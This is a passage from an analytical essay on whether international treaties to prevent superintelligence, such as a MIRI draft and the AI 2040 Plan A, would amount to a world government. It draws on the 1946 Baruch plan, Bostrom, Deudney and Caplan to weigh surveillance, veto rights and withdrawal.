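Plan A has less central authority than the MIRI draft, since each country regulates its own companies. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes governments looking at one another's research, talking about anything they dislike, and perhaps agreeing to ban it. In the scenario, governments everywhere ban a practice when most nations think it is unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

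A critical essay on the AI Futures Project's plan argues that probably no one could turn this into a formal procedure. Any tie-breaking rule that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa, and neither would be happy to give other countries the deciding vote. The lack of a procedure keeps Plan A from having a single ruler, but it leaves weaker countries with little protection. A government that can't formally block a decision has to rely on its bargaining power, and most governments have little.

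Plan A would also govern much more of life. The parties would limit the growth of compute and robots to one doubling a year. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says governments would pay the proceeds from these limits to citizens. That comes close to taxation, one of the powers Bostrom associates with a singleton, although each government would collect the money itself. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, so an agreement about AI would by then cover most of the economy.

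The critical essay objects that the equipment for monitoring chips could also let governments read nearly everything people ask AI to do. Plan A lets companies offer services guaranteed to keep no record of users' questions, but limits these to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Services with a looser, probabilistic guarantee could use up to 100 million, and those with no guarantee up to 100 billion. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private use and without its ban on new downloadable models. He also thinks surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives.

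Astral Codex Ten responds to similar fears of a "global panopticon" by listing what the chip rules would require. Chip factories and their customers would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. The essay recalls a Washington insider who was tired of hearing that only a world dictatorship could enforce rules like those that already applied to eggs or milk. This is a good answer about chip sales, but it doesn't address reading what the chips compute, which is more intrusive than inspecting a dairy.

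### From inspection to ownership in 1946

American officials faced a similar choice at the start of the nuclear age. In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to figure out how the world could use atomic energy without building bombs. A group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous nuclear plants itself, while countries could do safer work under license. The advisers had concluded that the simplest plan, in which countries would promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check, wouldn't work. Countries would still own plants that could produce material for bombs, and rivalry would push them to prepare to use those plants for bombs.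 Inspectors would also need to understand the plants as well as the people trying to deceive them did.

The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized those on its territory, everyone would know immediately, and other countries would have their own plants and time to respond. Plan A's data centers in Canada and Mongolia serve a related purpose, though they are meant to be easy for a rival to destroy.

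Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal to the United Nations, added penalties for violators in June. He said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", so that the Security Council could punish even its permanent members. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. It had reason to expect that a majority friendly to the United States would outvote it. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never put it into effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

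The task had started as stopping the spread of one weapon and had become international ownership of an industry, with punishment that no great power could block. Each step had a sensible reason. Inspection looked too weak, so the advisers wanted ownership. Ownership would achieve little if a country could seize a plant and then veto the response, so Baruch wanted to remove the veto.

The parties to an AI treaty could go through the same steps. If inspectors couldn't tell what a data center was computing, the parties might decide to run the largest data centers jointly. If the United States or China blocked an inspection, the other parties would want to take away its veto. The Soviet reaction suggests they would fail, because a great power may accept inspectors but probably won't agree to let a majority of other countries punish it.

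After the Baruch plan failed, governments settled for the weaker arrangement that the advisers had rejected. The advisers were partly right, since nine countries now have nuclear weapons, though nobody has used one in war since 1945.

### Preventive policing and mutual restraint

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom says the present world might be unable to cope with a very destructive technology, because governments can't watch their own people closely enough to stop a handful of them from using it, and nobody can reliably stop a government from using it. He argues that coping with such a technology might require extremely effective preventive policing within countries and effective global governance. To show how far the policing might have to go, he imagines everyone wearing a device that constantly records what they do. He doesn't recommend building this system now, and he discusses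 how a government could abuse it.

How much of this would be needed to prevent superintelligence depends on how many people can build it. If algorithms improved until a small cluster of chips was enough to build it, Bostrom's case for pervasive policing would apply much more directly.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney offers an alternative to world government. He argues that people need to avoid both anarchy, in which nothing restrains states from attacking one another, and hierarchy, in which nothing restrains the ruler. He uses "negarchy" for an order whose members prevent both by restraining one another. He thinks nuclear weapons make anarchy too dangerous, but that a world state that controlled them would also be dangerous. He argues that states should instead bind one another through arms control and shared institutions.

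His main historical example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. The states gave the federal government limited powers and kept their own militias. The Constitution divided federal power among Congress, the president and the courts so that nobody could easily take all of it. If that counts as mutual restraint, an inspection treaty with two or more strong members could too.

But that example ended in civil war. Eleven states tried to leave the union to protect slavery, and the federal government defeated them. The union survived, with a much stronger central government and no practical right to leave. Deudney shows that a middle course between anarchy and hierarchy is possible and can last for decades, but his example is less encouraging about what happens when a powerful member no longer accepts the restraint.

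### The risk of permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that world government is itself a catastrophic risk. He says that past totalitarian governments softened or collapsed partly because their leaders died and their successors lost faith, and partly because people could see that life was better abroad. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign countries for comparison, and new technology might help it manage succession. He also warns that fear of other catastrophes could lead people to accept such a government.

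Caplan guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and 25 percent if it fell to one. These are personal estimates, not based on data. If they were right and such a tyranny were as bad as extinction, moving from many countries to one would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 25 percentage points.

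A treaty that covered only AI wouldn't reduce the number of countries. People could still compare governments and move abroad, so most of the protection Caplan values would remain. He might worry more about governments misusing the inspections. The checks in the MIRI draft protect the American and Chinese governments from each other but do little to protect citizens from their own government, which could use the treaty's powers to track researchers for other purposes.

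Scher and colleagues reply that a race would concentrate power even more, and that many of the powers they ask for already exist. The US government inspects nuclear facilities, restricts some nuclear research, controls exports and carries out extensive surveillance.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how racing could produce a singleton. Suppose the first project to build AI as capable as people can quickly use it to develop a superintelligence that obeys the project. The project could then automate most of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. Whoever ran it would be a world government without any treaty. According to the note, governments would probably take over a private company before it got that far, but they would be acting in haste.

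If this is likely, fear of a singleton is a reason to support a treaty. But that outcome depends on AI improving very fast in one place. The note also considers a future in which progress slows, competitors soon catch up and existing governments adjust. In that case, a race might leave power divided among many companies and countries, and the treaty would be the more centralized option.

Kokotajlo says Plan A would leave power less concentrated than the alternatives his team considered, though perhaps more concentrated than it is today. He worries about "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" sharing control of AI even if no single company or country has a monopoly, which is one reason he wants companies to publish their research.

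A reader of the critical essay doubted that such protections would survive. He argued that governments could agree on a version of any plan they were asked to carry out that gave themselves more power. For instance, the United States and China could keep the monitoring equipment and drop the promise of privacy. Protections are more likely to last if one of the governments would lose something by abandoning them. Each has a strong interest in seeing what the other's chips are doing but little interest in protecting the other's citizens.

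### Members who can leave, and members who can't

Suppose American voters elect a president who wants to build superintelligence. If the United States can leave the treaty and keep its chips, the ban lasts only as long as American governments support it. If it can't leave, someone must be able to stop it, and must therefore be stronger than the American government on this issue. The first power in Bostrom's definition of a singleton is the ability to defeat any challenge to its own supremacy.

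Veto rights raise the same difficulty. If China can veto an inspection on its own territory, inspectors may miss a secret project there, but if nobody can veto inspections, China has accepted a higher authority.

Under the MIRI draft, weak countries can't block the council or escape the ban, but nobody could be sure of stopping the United States or China. The treaty might therefore keep superintelligence out of most countries for a very long time, but it would depend on the continued consent of the two countries most able to build it.

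Closing down the chip industry would reduce the difficulty, because a government that withdrew would need years to rebuild it. The delay would help a treaty survive the election of a government that opposed it, but wouldn't help against a country that still wanted superintelligence after rebuilding, unless other countries were willing and able to use force.

### Final authority over one subject

Some supporters of a treaty would answer that a body with final authority over a single subject isn't a supreme authority. An air traffic controller decides which planes may land but doesn't govern the passengers. An AI inspectorate could likewise decide who may conduct large training runs without having any say over religion, borders or schools.

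This reply narrows the original argument. Permanent control of superintelligence may require someone to have final authority over who builds it, but that doesn't mean anyone needs final authority over everything else. People who fear a world government could accept this narrower conclusion much more easily.

One of three difficulties is that somebody has to decide what the treaty covers. Under the MIRI draft, the council would decide, and it could extend the treaty to new kinds of research or smaller computers without asking other members. The limits on the council's authority would hold only if the United States and China respected them, or if each stopped the other from going further.

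Another problem is that force available for one purpose can be used for others. An air traffic controller can rely on the police, who can overpower a pilot. But an inspectorate that could always prevail over the United States would need an army stronger than the American one, and it could use the same army in a dispute about trade or territory. The danger would be smaller if the inspectorate had no army and separate governments supplied the force when they agreed it was necessary, but those governments might refuse.

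The last difficulty arises if the regime ever permits someone to build superintelligence. Its authority over AI is a narrow power as long as it refuses every such project. Once a permitted project succeeds, the people who direct it might control the economy and the strongest weapons, as Forethought describes. A regime whose authority was limited during the ban could therefore create a singleton by lifting the ban. To avoid this, the parties would have to agree how to share control of the permitted project before it succeeded.

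### Two powers that check each other

Another answer is that two governments watching each other aren't one agency. Under the treaty, the United States and China could threaten each other, but neither could give the other orders, so neither would be supreme. This is the kind of restraint Deudney has in mind, and it describes both the MIRI draft and Plan A fairly well.

When the United States and China agree, they can act toward other countries as a single authority, just as a parliament can make binding decisions even though its members often disagree. If a country wanted AI chips, both powers would refuse, and it would have nobody else to ask. When the two powers disagree, they have no common authority, because each can stop the council from acting and neither can be sure of winning a fight. The regime would therefore be close to a singleton for most of the world most of the time, but not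 in a dispute between the United States and China, which would matter most.

The treaty's supporters can therefore avoid a supreme authority over the great powers, but they have to give up certainty. Each power would comply because it expected the other to notice a violation and respond. That could work for a long time, but it couldn't ensure the permanent prevention that the original argument requires, because one power might eventually miscalculate or decide that the risk was worth taking.

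A supreme authority couldn't ensure that uncontrolled superintelligence is never built, either. Bostrom says only that a singleton might be permanently stable, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. Even a stable singleton might wrongly conclude that it knew how to build a safe superintelligence, and no other government would be strong enough to stop it. Under a treaty that gave two governments a veto, both would have to make that mistake before one could be built, unless one of them broke the treaty.
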